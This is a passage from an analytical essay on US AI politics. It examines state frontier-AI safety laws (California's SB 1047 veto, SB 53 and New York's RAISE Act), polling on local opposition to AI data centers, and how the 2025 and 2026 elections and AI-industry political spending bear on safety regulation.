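The CHIPS and Science Act included a small version of the plan, authorizing $10 billion over five years for regional Tech Hubs. The Commerce Department chose 31 places to compete for the money, but by January 2025 it had awarded only about $714 million, to 18 of them. In May the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the six most recent awards, worth about $210 million, and announced a new competition. The National Science Foundation started a similar program called Regional Innovation Engines. Its first ten winners, announced in 2024, each got up to $15 million for two years and could receive up to $160 million over ten. Both programs are too small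 and too new to have changed how Congress votes.

Since 1979, the National Science Foundation's EPSCoR program has reserved some money for states that win little of the foundation's funding in open competition. About half the states now qualify, and they elect about half the Senate. The CHIPS and Science Act directed the foundation to raise these states' share of its funding to 20 percent by 2029.

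Trump's budget for fiscal 2026 would have cut the foundation from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Jerry Moran, the senator in charge of its budget, is a Republican from Kansas, an EPSCoR state, and his committee proposed keeping the full $9 billion. His House counterpart, Hal Rogers, is a Republican from Kentucky, another EPSCoR state, but the House committee proposed only $7 billion. In January 2026, large majorities of both parties in Congress approved $8.75 billion.

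Republicans from states with modest research programs rejected most of the cut their own president had requested. Gruber and Johnson would expect this. But members from Massachusetts and California, which get far more research money, also opposed the cut, and the vote was too one-sided to show how much EPSCoR mattered. Moran and Rogers could also change the president's request in committee, whereas Republicans who wanted to save the clean energy credits had to vote on his whole agenda at once.

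### California's vetoed bill

Most frontier developers are based in or near San Francisco, and California has 32 of the top 50 AI companies, according to Built In. Safety regulation applies directly to these companies, so if a local industry can prevent regulation anywhere, it should be able to do so in California.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire independent auditors and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state could have sued violators. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna of Silicon Valley, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and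 he did.

Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He began his veto message by noting how many of the leading AI companies were in California. His main stated reason was that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic functions, whether or not a company was using a model for something risky.

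Some people in the industry disagreed with their employers. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Coal miners rarely campaign for limits on coal, but AI researchers can find other well-paid work, and some took their jobs because they worry about the technology. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, represented San Francisco, the city with the largest stake in the companies the bill would regulate.

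### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. It requires frontier developers to publish reports on how they test their models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a detailed safety framework, according to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote.

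New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The table shows what each state gave up.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
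|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Over $100 million to train a model | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Bans release of a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

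The final laws mostly require companies to explain what they are doing about catastrophic risk. Neither lets the state stop a release simply because a model is too dangerous. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that must publish a safety framework under SB 53.

SB 53 also makes Newsom's stated reason for the veto harder to accept. He had objected to a law that covered only the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies. The most important change was lighter duties. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, while OpenAI kept arguing for national rules.

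### Whether a home industry weakens the law

These changes suggest that California's AI companies weakened the state's law. They opposed strict duties, the governor stopped those duties, and the next bill left them out. But companies can lobby governors in any state, and New York also weakened its law, although few frontier developers have their headquarters there. The law firm Cooley (2026) found that many state AI laws had been significantly changed or delayed since they passed. For example, Colorado, which has no leading frontier developer, postponed its law on high-risk uses of AI.

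Hosting the industry also helped California legislate. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to study frontier AI. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and all three became part of SB 53. Few other states could have assembled such a group from their own universities and institutes. A frontier developer would also struggle to punish California by leaving, because its researchers live there and the state is too large a market to give up.

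Being home to AI companies seems to have affected both how soon California acted and how strictly it regulated. Its legislators understood the companies well enough to write a detailed law, but its governor rejected a strict one because he valued the companies. New York then copied much of the law California adopted, which suggests that an industry's influence in its home state can weaken the law in other states too.

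A state can regulate frontier developers without hosting them. Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law when it enacted SB 315 in 2026, following the California and New York model, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine, which represents startups, worries that rules written for the richest developers will also burden smaller companies that build on their models.

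All three states are large and had Democratic governors and legislatures when they acted. Republican-controlled Texas passed a broad AI law in 2025, but it mainly restricts harmful uses. In Virginia, the state with the most data centers, Republican Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill on high-risk uses of AI in March 2025 and warned that it would discourage investment and new jobs. Democrats have controlled Virginia's government since January 2026 and have not passed a frontier safety law, but neither have most other Democratic states, including many with far fewer data centers.

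## Whether people object to the building or to AI

In 2023, 69 percent of Virginia voters said they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community. By late March 2026, only 35 percent said so, according to a poll of 1,101 registered voters that Halper, Clement and colleagues reported in *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers, voters have turned against them*.

Anger at data centers will produce votes for safety regulation only if it extends to AI itself. A resident who objects only to the noise has no further complaint once the developer leaves, while a neighbor who fears what AI will do to the country is just as afraid if the developer builds in the next state. Even that neighbor may want Congress to protect jobs or tax AI companies rather than require audits of frontier models. Most polls cover whether opposition to data centers extends to AI, but not whether opposition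 to AI leads to support for safety rules.

### How fast opposition has grown

Opposition to local data centers rose substantially within months when pollsters repeated the same question. The share of Americans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March 2026 to 61 percent in a survey of 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). A Politico poll asked about a data center within three miles of home and found that opposition rose from 33 to 53 percent among Kamala Harris voters and from 26 to 33 percent among Trump voters between January and July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

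The overall level of opposition is harder to establish because it depends heavily on the question. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 percent of people opposed a data center "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology" when Gallup asked in March, while only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant. Gallup's question had no middle answer, whereas Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did so in the summer. This may explain much of the 22-point gap between two polls from nearly the same weeks. In June the University of Virginia's National Security Institute used almost the same wording as Gallup but allowed "no opinion", and its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found 65 percent opposed among more than 3,200 adults.

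Other polls found much less opposition. Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist, surveyed 1,000 people in November 2025 and found about 40 percent in favor of a local data center and 32 percent against, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, found a similar split among 6,872 registered voters in May, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

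Two August polls differed by 29 points on the share of people who oppose data centers. The polling firm Public First and ITIF, a think tank that favors building more data centers, found 46 percent opposed, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Heatmap found 75 percent opposed among 2,045 registered voters, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

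| Survey | Dates | What the question was about | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansolabehere | November 2025 | A data center in your area, along with three other facilities | 32% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | New data centers in your area | 49% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | A data center in your area to support AI | 71% |
| Milltown | May 10–20 | A data center near your home | 34% |
| National Security Institute | June | A data center in your local area to support AI | 65% |
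| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | New data centers in your area | 61% |
| Politico | July | A data center within 3 miles of your home | 41% |
| Public First and ITIF | August 8–12 | A data center in your community, along with nine other projects | 46% |
| Heatmap | Mid-August | A data center near your home | 75% |

Only the two Annenberg rows are a fair comparison over time, so the table does not show that opposition halved between March and May and then nearly doubled by June.

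### Whether living nearby matters

National polls mostly have not found that people who live near a data center are more hostile to data centers than people who don't, as we would expect if data centers created opponents in the places that host them. Gallup found no meaningful difference between residents of cities, suburbs and rural areas. The Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026) found that people held similar views about data centers' effects on jobs, energy and the environment regardless of how far they lived from one.

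However, Pew's measure of distance is loose. About 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of a working data center, according to ConstructConnect's *Data Centers Headed to Rural America*, which summarizes the Pew analysis. Most of these data centers are in urban areas, where a person could live four miles from one and never notice it. Stokes found that Ontario's government lost votes over wind turbines only within about 3 kilometers (two miles) of them.

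Milltown's survey found that 8 percent of opponents know of a data center near their home, which means that few opponents are reacting to one they have seen or heard for themselves. The finding is widely misreported as 8 percent living near one, for example in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026). More than a third of Americans live within five miles of a data center, so many opponents probably have one nearby without knowing it.

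People who oppose data centers may be reacting to local proposals or to news about other places. *Texans' Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 Texas poll, 62 percent of rural voters opposed a data center in their community, compared with 45 percent of urban voters. Most new data centers are planned for rural areas, and rural Texans were also more likely to have heard a lot about them. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a national January survey of 8,512 adults in which 67 percent of people who had heard a lot about data centers said they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little. People who already dislike data centers may follow the news more closely. But if the news itself changes minds, a fight in one county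 can create opponents in counties where nobody plans to build.

Support for bans does not closely follow the location of data centers either. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,187 people in which 35 percent supported a national ban, 20 percent opposed it and 45 percent were unsure. Including people who wanted only a state ban, 46 percent supported a ban. Supporters of a state ban outnumbered opponents everywhere except Wyoming and Alabama. They were an overwhelming majority in Maine and Vermont, which have few data centers, but also in Georgia, which has many. Support was high but less overwhelming in Virginia, Texas and Ohio. These differences are rough estimates because the average state had only about 44 respondents. Many people also had unsettled views, since about a tenth of the sample supported both some kind of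 ban and a data center in their own county.

Even residents of Loudoun County seem to know little about how data centers have benefited them. The county's real estate tax rate has fallen sharply, yet 51 percent of Loudoun voters in the Virginia poll said data centers were making their tax bills worse. Only 25 percent saw a good effect on property tax rates. The poll included 160 Loudoun voters, so either figure could be off by about 8 points, but the first would still be larger. Homeowners who don't believe they benefit have little reason to defend the industry.

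### Signs that people are judging the building

The Annenberg surveys provide the main evidence that people think about data centers and AI separately. Over four months, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of people who said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. The share who expected AI to harm the country over the next decade was 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer, too small a change to be meaningful. If local fights over data centers were building support for AI regulation, one might expect some sign of it in these results.

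But the surveys could easily have missed a shift among the new opponents of data centers. Suppose the 12 percent of adults who turned against data centers were otherwise like everyone else. About two-thirds of them would already have said that the government did too little, leaving only about 4 percent of adults who could have changed their answer. If all of them had, the total would have risen from 68 to 72 percent, and two surveys of this size can't reliably detect a change of less than about 5 points. The result therefore rules out only a large shift across the whole public.

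Annenberg's comparison of AI users with nonusers is more telling, and it suggests that dislike of AI is not the main reason people oppose data centers. Heavy users were much less likely than people who had not used AI in the past month to expect it to harm the country (29 percent versus 54 percent), but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60 percent versus 64 percent).

Ansolabehere's survey suggests that people judge a data center much as they judge other large projects. He asked about four types of facility and scored the answers from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Petrochemical plants scored 0.37, data centers 0.51, car factories 0.57, and e-commerce warehouses 0.61. Two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices, but nearly as many expected it to bring lasting jobs. Beliefs about its effect on the local quality of life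 were nearly three times as important to their support as any other belief he measured, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

However, he measured beliefs about prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. None was about AI, so the analysis could not have found that AI mattered. "Quality of life" is also vague enough to include other objections. Someone who opposes a data center because they distrust AI companies may well say that it would make their town a worse place to live.

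People who explain their opposition in their own words usually give reasons other than AI. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in a follow-up survey in April, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, about a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI. In the National Security Institute's survey, the words opponents used most often were "water", "resources" and "environment". The institute also listed five possible influences, including AI development, and nearly 80 percent of people said that all five had affected their view. Most people therefore agree that AI matters to them when a pollster suggests it, but they also agree that the other listed influences matter.

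Many opponents would also change their minds for money. The institute asked the 2,642 people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate, paid to every resident, would win them over. The median answer was $10,000. It rose to $25,000 for households earning between $75,000 and $150,000, and to $50,000 for those earning more. If people meant what they said, a $10,000 rebate would bring total support to nearly 60 percent. The rebate would cost $240 million in a county of median size, which is 2.4 percent of the original budget for Meta's Louisiana campus.

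People who would accept a data center for $10,000 are probably worried more about living near it than about AI, although someone who fears AI might also take the money, reasoning that the company will build somewhere anyway. Another 22 percent would accept one only for a rebate of more than $1 million. Some of them may object to AI on principle, but people can also easily name an absurd price when the rebate is hypothetical.

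### Signs that people are judging AI

Data centers are less popular when people are told they are for AI. Public First and ITIF asked 2,007 adults what they wanted more of in the United States. For data centers that handle online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42 percent were in favor and 24 percent opposed. For data centers that train AI models, 31 percent were in favor and 33 percent opposed. Net support, the share in favor minus the share opposed, was therefore 20 points lower for the AI data centers. It was 26 points lower among people planning to vote Democratic in the midterms and 13 points lower among those planning to vote Republican.

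Respondents might have assumed that data centers for AI use more electricity and water than other data centers, which is often true. But that can't explain their answers about offices, which use little of either. Only 34 percent wanted more office space for American companies to open AI laboratories, and 29 percent were opposed, a worse result than for data centers that store government records. The people who were opposed were probably objecting to AI.

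Location mattered about as much as purpose. Net support was minus 20 for a data center "in your community" and minus 2 for AI training centers somewhere in the country. An opponent at a town meeting may therefore object to both the building and AI, and a pollster who forces a choice between them will get a misleading answer.

In an experiment directly relevant to Ansolabehere's conclusion, the National Security Institute randomly assigned people to consider a data center, a landfill, a distribution warehouse or a nuclear power plant. According to its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people weighed the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but those who considered a data center were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large".

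Random assignment makes the comparison between facilities fair, because the people who judged data centers were otherwise like those who judged landfills. But the institute could not randomly assign people's opinions of AI. Someone who distrusts all large companies might dislike both AI and data centers without either opinion causing the other. The Monitor also gives no effect sizes for this experiment, so readers can't tell how much of the opposition comes from views of AI.

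Milltown reached a similar conclusion from its May survey. Attitudes toward AI and large technology companies were a stronger indicator of opposition than living near a data center, according to RCPmag's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026). But living near one predicts almost nothing, so a stronger indicator could still be weak. In Texas, the groups most opposed to data centers also expected the most economic harm from AI. Among Democrats, 71 percent opposed a local data center and 61 percent expected AI to hurt the economy. Among Republicans, 44 percent opposed one and 40 percent expected economic harm. Henson acknowledges that the poll did not ask people why they opposed data centers, and party loyalty could explain both answers.

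Miquel Vila, who tracks local opposition for the research project Data Center Watch, is more certain. "What they oppose is AI," he told Bove, referring to people who fight data centers even though none is planned near them. He may be right about the activists he follows, who have thought about the subject far more than the typical poll respondent.

### Why the surveys disagree

Ansolabehere and the National Security Institute may disagree partly because they surveyed people at different times, so both could be right about the period they studied. Ansolabehere surveyed people in November 2025, when more of them supported a local data center than opposed it. The institute began its surveys in June 2026, after months of protests and news coverage that connected the buildings with AI.

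The institute's findings and Annenberg's both come from the summer and fall of 2026, so timing can't reconcile them. They may both be correct, however, if Annenberg's describe changes in opinion and the institute's describe levels. For example, a woman might have thought in March that the government was doing too little about AI, but had no opinion about data centers. By July she has learned what data centers are for, and she opposes one in her town. Annenberg would record a new opponent whose view of regulation had not changed, while the institute would find that she was judging the AI industry.

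In that example, her view of AI caused her opposition to the building. If most opponents are like her, fights over data center sites don't create new supporters of AI regulation. They may still give existing supporters a reason to attend meetings and contact politicians, which helps a cause that most people support but few act on. However, this account predicts that heavy AI users would oppose data centers less than nonusers do, but they don't, so some of the opposition must come from people who just don't want the building.

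Survey wording can also mix views of AI with party politics. In an experiment described in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, half of adults supported a plan to build more data centers, but support was lower when the question tied the plan to President Trump and a push for AI. The drop could be a reaction to either Trump or the AI push.

There is much less evidence for the second step, from objecting to AI to supporting safety rules. People who say that the government does too little to regulate AI may not be thinking of catastrophic risks. Annenberg asked about 13 areas, and respondents were most pessimistic about privacy, followed by children's safety online and jobs. In Milltown's survey, 67 percent were concerned about rising energy bills, and 59 percent were concerned that the gains from AI would go to companies. Congress could respond to all of these concerns without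 requiring audits of frontier models.

Advocates of safety regulation can easily read too much into such polls. In July 2026, ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) reported that 71 percent of 2,202 registered voters wanted stronger rules or limits for data centers, but these measures are not safety regulation. The figure combines 42 percent who wanted companies to disclose energy use and follow stronger rules to protect local residents with 29 percent who wanted communities to limit construction.

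### What a better survey would ask

To find out whether opposition to a data center carries over to AI, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after a developer proposes a data center near them. They would also need to interview people in similar places with no proposal, because national news changes opinions everywhere. Suppose support for letting the government block a dangerous model rose from 60 to 68 percent in counties with a new proposal and from 60 to 65 percent in the others. The difference-in-differences estimate of the proposal's effect would be 3 percentage points.

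The survey would have to ask separately about specific rules, such as independent audits of frontier models, government power to stop a release, federal preemption of state AI laws, electricity charges for data centers and local control over zoning. If a proposed data center raised support only for the last two, people would be objecting to the building. If it also raised support for audits and for blocking releases, opposition to the data center would have led to support for safety regulation too. The survey should also ask how much each issue matters to people, since a voter can favor audits but give them little thought. Half the sample should get the questions about AI models before any mention of data centers, to show whether the order affects the answers.

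A cheaper alternative is to show a random half of a national sample a realistic proposal for their own county, then ask everyone about the same rules. The National Security Institute used a similar method to study which local investments people would want from a developer. It asked for their views before and after randomly assigning them to one of four conditions. But reading about a proposal for two minutes differs from spending a year fighting one alongside neighbors, some of whom may have strong opinions about AI.

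Researchers have plenty of places to study, but it is hard to start surveying early enough. Developers often keep their plans secret while they buy land, so a survey team would have to guess which counties will receive proposals and start interviewing residents before they have a reason to care.

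## Elections and votes on AI law since 2025

People who tell pollsters they oppose a data center may still vote for the politician who approved it. Election results are better evidence than polls of whether politicians lose their jobs over where data centers are built, and later votes can show whether their replacements restrained frontier AI.

### Local officials and the Virginia legislature

Ann Wheeler, the Democratic chair of the county board in Prince William, Virginia, supported a huge data center development beside a Civil War battlefield. In June 2023 she lost her party's primary to Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed it. Both candidates were Democrats, so a swing between the parties can't explain the result.

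In November 2025, John McAuliff, a Democrat who campaigned against data centers, unseated Republican Geary Higgins in a Virginia House of Delegates district that includes western Loudoun County. But Democrats gained 13 seats in the House that year, many of them far from Loudoun, so McAuliff might have won without the data center issue.

Officials also change course to avoid a vote, and a count of defeated officials would miss these cases. In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought the city's data center ordinance was too weak submitted 700 signatures to force a referendum on it. The council voted 4 to 2 to repeal the ordinance, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at the next meeting.

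### Georgia's utility commission

The Georgia Public Service Commission, whose five members are elected statewide, regulates what the utility Georgia Power charges. In November 2025 two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, beat Republican incumbents with more than 60 percent of the vote each, in a state that Donald Trump had carried a year earlier. Swartz (2026) reports in *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* that the commission had approved six rate increases in three years, which added $43 a month to the average household's bill.

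Much of the money from those increases paid for fuel and for two new reactors at the Plant Vogtle nuclear power station, and data centers were not the main reason for them. Turnout was also low, and Atlanta, which is heavily Democratic, was electing a mayor on the same day. But many critics of the commission attacked its handling of Georgia Power's contracts with data centers, so voters had heard the increases and data centers discussed together.

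In November 2026 Hubbard kept his seat and another Democrat, Shelia Edwards, won an open one, which gives the party three of the five seats. Pro-industry groups spent more than $3 million to support Edwards's opponent, and climate groups raised more than $2 million for Democratic candidates. Georgia Power had already frozen its basic rates and then lowered bills over the summer. Either voters were still angry about the earlier increases or the Democrats benefited from a good year for their party. *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (Krugman, 2026) reports that Democrats also won some similar races in other Republican-leaning states, which fits both explanations.

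The new majority must deal with a planned OpenAI data center in Savannah that needs about 3,200 megawatts. Georgia Power said the deal would cut a typical customer's bill by $15 a month, according to *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* (Sanders, 2026). That cut would reverse about a third of the $43 increase and give millions of customers a small financial interest in the project. Customers can't easily check the claim because the utility blacked out the contract before releasing it, according to Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026).

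The commission can decide how much the data center's electricity costs and who pays for the power plants, but it can't require OpenAI to audit a model.

### Ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry. The table groups the results listed in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Result | Measures | Where |
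|---|---|---|
| Voters passed a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Voters passed a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Voters passed a six-month construction moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Voters passed zoning, voter approval or financial requirements | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Voters rejected a rezoning or another step toward a project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Voters opposed data centers in a nonbinding question | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |
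| Voters rejected a new review requirement | 1 | North Dakota |

These places are in ten states, and Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, gives the number as thirteen. Voters had also favored limits in all six measures earlier that year. Four more votes were due in December, according to McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026). Two of them, in Clarksville, Arkansas, concerned up to $55 billion in bonds for a single project.

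Most of the reported margins were wide. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a developer is building a large campus for OpenAI and Oracle, voters decided 66 to 34 percent in the spring to require voter approval for large tax incentive districts. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that in Illinois, nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet opposed data centers for AI, 77.5 percent in Bloomington supported a moratorium on the largest data centers, and 83 percent in Chouteau Township opposed future construction. In Ohio, a leader of the campaign told Ruddock that restrictions had passed with 70 percent or more in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton.

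These results are better evidence of opposition to data centers than any candidate's victory, because voters were asked directly about data centers and the question had no party label. Urbana is in a county that Trump won easily in 2024. In a town where 30 percent of voters are Democrats, a measure that gets 70 percent of the vote must have the support of at least 57 percent of the other voters, even if every Democrat votes for it.

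However, the places that voted were not a random sample. In many of them, residents had organized to put a measure on the ballot, which they would be unlikely to do where data centers are popular. No statewide measure on data centers reached voters in 2026. Organizers in Ohio had until July 1 to collect 413,487 signatures for a constitutional amendment to ban data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, but the amendment was not on the November ballot.

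All 41 measures were about construction. According to Bonatesta, the one in Grove City, Ohio, requires voter approval for any development that exceeds set limits on land, power or water use, so it would apply to a factory as well as a data center.

### Governors and what they promised

Democrats won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott, who had $106 million in campaign funds. Gioino's *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (2026) reports that the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost in Ohio after spending heavily on his own campaign.

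Candidates and their allies spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race after calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Husted had helped bring Intel's chip factories to Ohio. Brown used Husted's links to the technology industry against him, although under Mayhew's theory a record of attracting investment should have helped Husted.

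The winners in the table made specific promises about data centers.

| Winner | Office | Position on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Gina Hinojosa | Governor of Texas | A moratorium until the legislature can pass restrictions |
| James Talarico | U.S. senator, Texas | End the state sales tax exemption |
| Clayton Tucker | Agriculture commissioner, Texas | Help communities fight projects |
| Keisha Lance Bottoms | Governor of Georgia | A statewide construction moratorium |
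| David Crowley | Governor of Wisconsin | A moratorium, and an end to the sales tax exemption |
| Hannah Pingree | Governor of Maine | A statewide construction moratorium |
| Abdul El-Sayed | U.S. senator, Michigan | A local moratorium, plus federal regulation of data centers |

None of these promises would require a company to test a frontier model, hire an auditor or delay a release. Some are also outside the winner's power. Talarico, for example, will have a vote on federal safety bills but not on Texas sales tax. He may well support safety regulation, but voters could prefer him to his opponent for his stand on data centers without considering it. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign.

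Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centers, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. When nearly every winner in both parties takes the same side, the issue gives voters little basis for choosing between candidates, but it can still change what candidates promise. In Wisconsin, Crowley first opposed a moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany.

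OpenAI responded to the election two days later by asking lawmakers to write "clear rules for how the industry builds". That request is consistent with Schneier's suspicion that AI companies can tolerate a debate about buildings. OpenAI may also support rules for models, but the voters it was trying to reassure had mostly voted on construction.

### A national swing to the Democrats

Democrats took both chambers of Congress in November and gained a net 262 state legislative seats, with some races still uncalled two days after the vote. They added members in 54 legislative chambers, and Republicans in none. A party that gains almost everywhere will also gain in places with data centers, so victories in Texas or Georgia are not by themselves evidence that data centers mattered.

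Researchers could isolate a local effect by comparing how much the vote moved in counties with and without a siting fight. Suppose Democrats gained 9 percentage points in Ohio counties with a fight and 8 points in similar counties without one. The fights would account for 1 point and the national swing for the other 8. This comparison could miss part of the effect, because voters in counties with no proposed data center may also have seen the advertisements and worried about their own electricity bills. Any resulting shift in their votes would be counted as part of the national swing.

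Reports conflict on how much voters cared. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters. A nationwide poll that Miller cites found that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their choice. Both can be true, because a voter may name prices as her top issue and still agree, when a pollster asks, that data centers were a major factor. Four survey researchers argue for a larger effect in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), saying that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt the party. Their August survey found that 52 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center. This shows that Democrats had an opening, but not how many Republicans changed their votes.

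The election is also relevant to Karpf's "bankshot", in which local fights eventually lower AI stock prices and weaken the industry's executives. Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the vote. Investors may have feared limits on construction, but they may also have been reacting to the new Congress. The sell-off did not by itself produce any safety rule.

### What pro-AI groups spent

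Leading the Future is a network of political committees that favors light regulation of AI. Its main donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its largest rival is Public First, a network led by Brad Carson that supports safety regulation. Carson's network has no connection to the polling firm of the same name.

The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes figures from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million went to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Bores lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June.

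Both sides cared about Bores because of the law he had written. His district has no large AI campus, yet about 42 percent of the two networks' primary spending went to his race. An industry that can spend millions against a safety advocate anywhere in the country has less need for local supporters in every district. However, Bores had several opponents and lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher, so the result does not prove that the advertisements defeated him or that voters rejected safety regulation.

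Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most of the Republicans that AI groups backed lost, including in South Carolina, where the groups had made their biggest general election bet.

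In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counts the AI groups together with the cryptocurrency industry's larger political operation. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that news organizations called, and they spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. They did much better in safe seats, but White points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that those candidates were always going to win. A group that backs Republicans in a Democratic year will lose many close races whatever voters think of AI, so these defeats are weak evidence of a backlash against the industry.

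### The 2025 freeze on state AI laws

Congress's clearest vote on AI law in 2025 came before most of these elections. The House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. It would have blocked state safety laws like those California and New York later adopted, without setting a federal safety standard.

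The freeze might also have blocked some data center rules. According to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, the text defined an AI system to include hardware and utilities that use AI. The text also exempted laws that "streamline" zoning and permitting, which suggests its drafters had physical facilities in mind. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned at the time that states would lose authority over data centers. But the freeze never mentioned data centers and didn't block laws that treated AI like other technology, so courts would have had to decide how far it went. Center for American Progress Action opposes the freeze and reads it most broadly.

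In May 2025 Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed removing the freeze. The committee rejected his amendment 29 to 24, along party lines. The full House then passed the bill with the freeze in it.

Senate rules let a budget bill pass with a simple majority but exclude provisions that have little to do with money. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the freeze as a condition on federal broadband funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected partly because her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she withdrew her support when critics said the exceptions were too narrow. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop the freeze.

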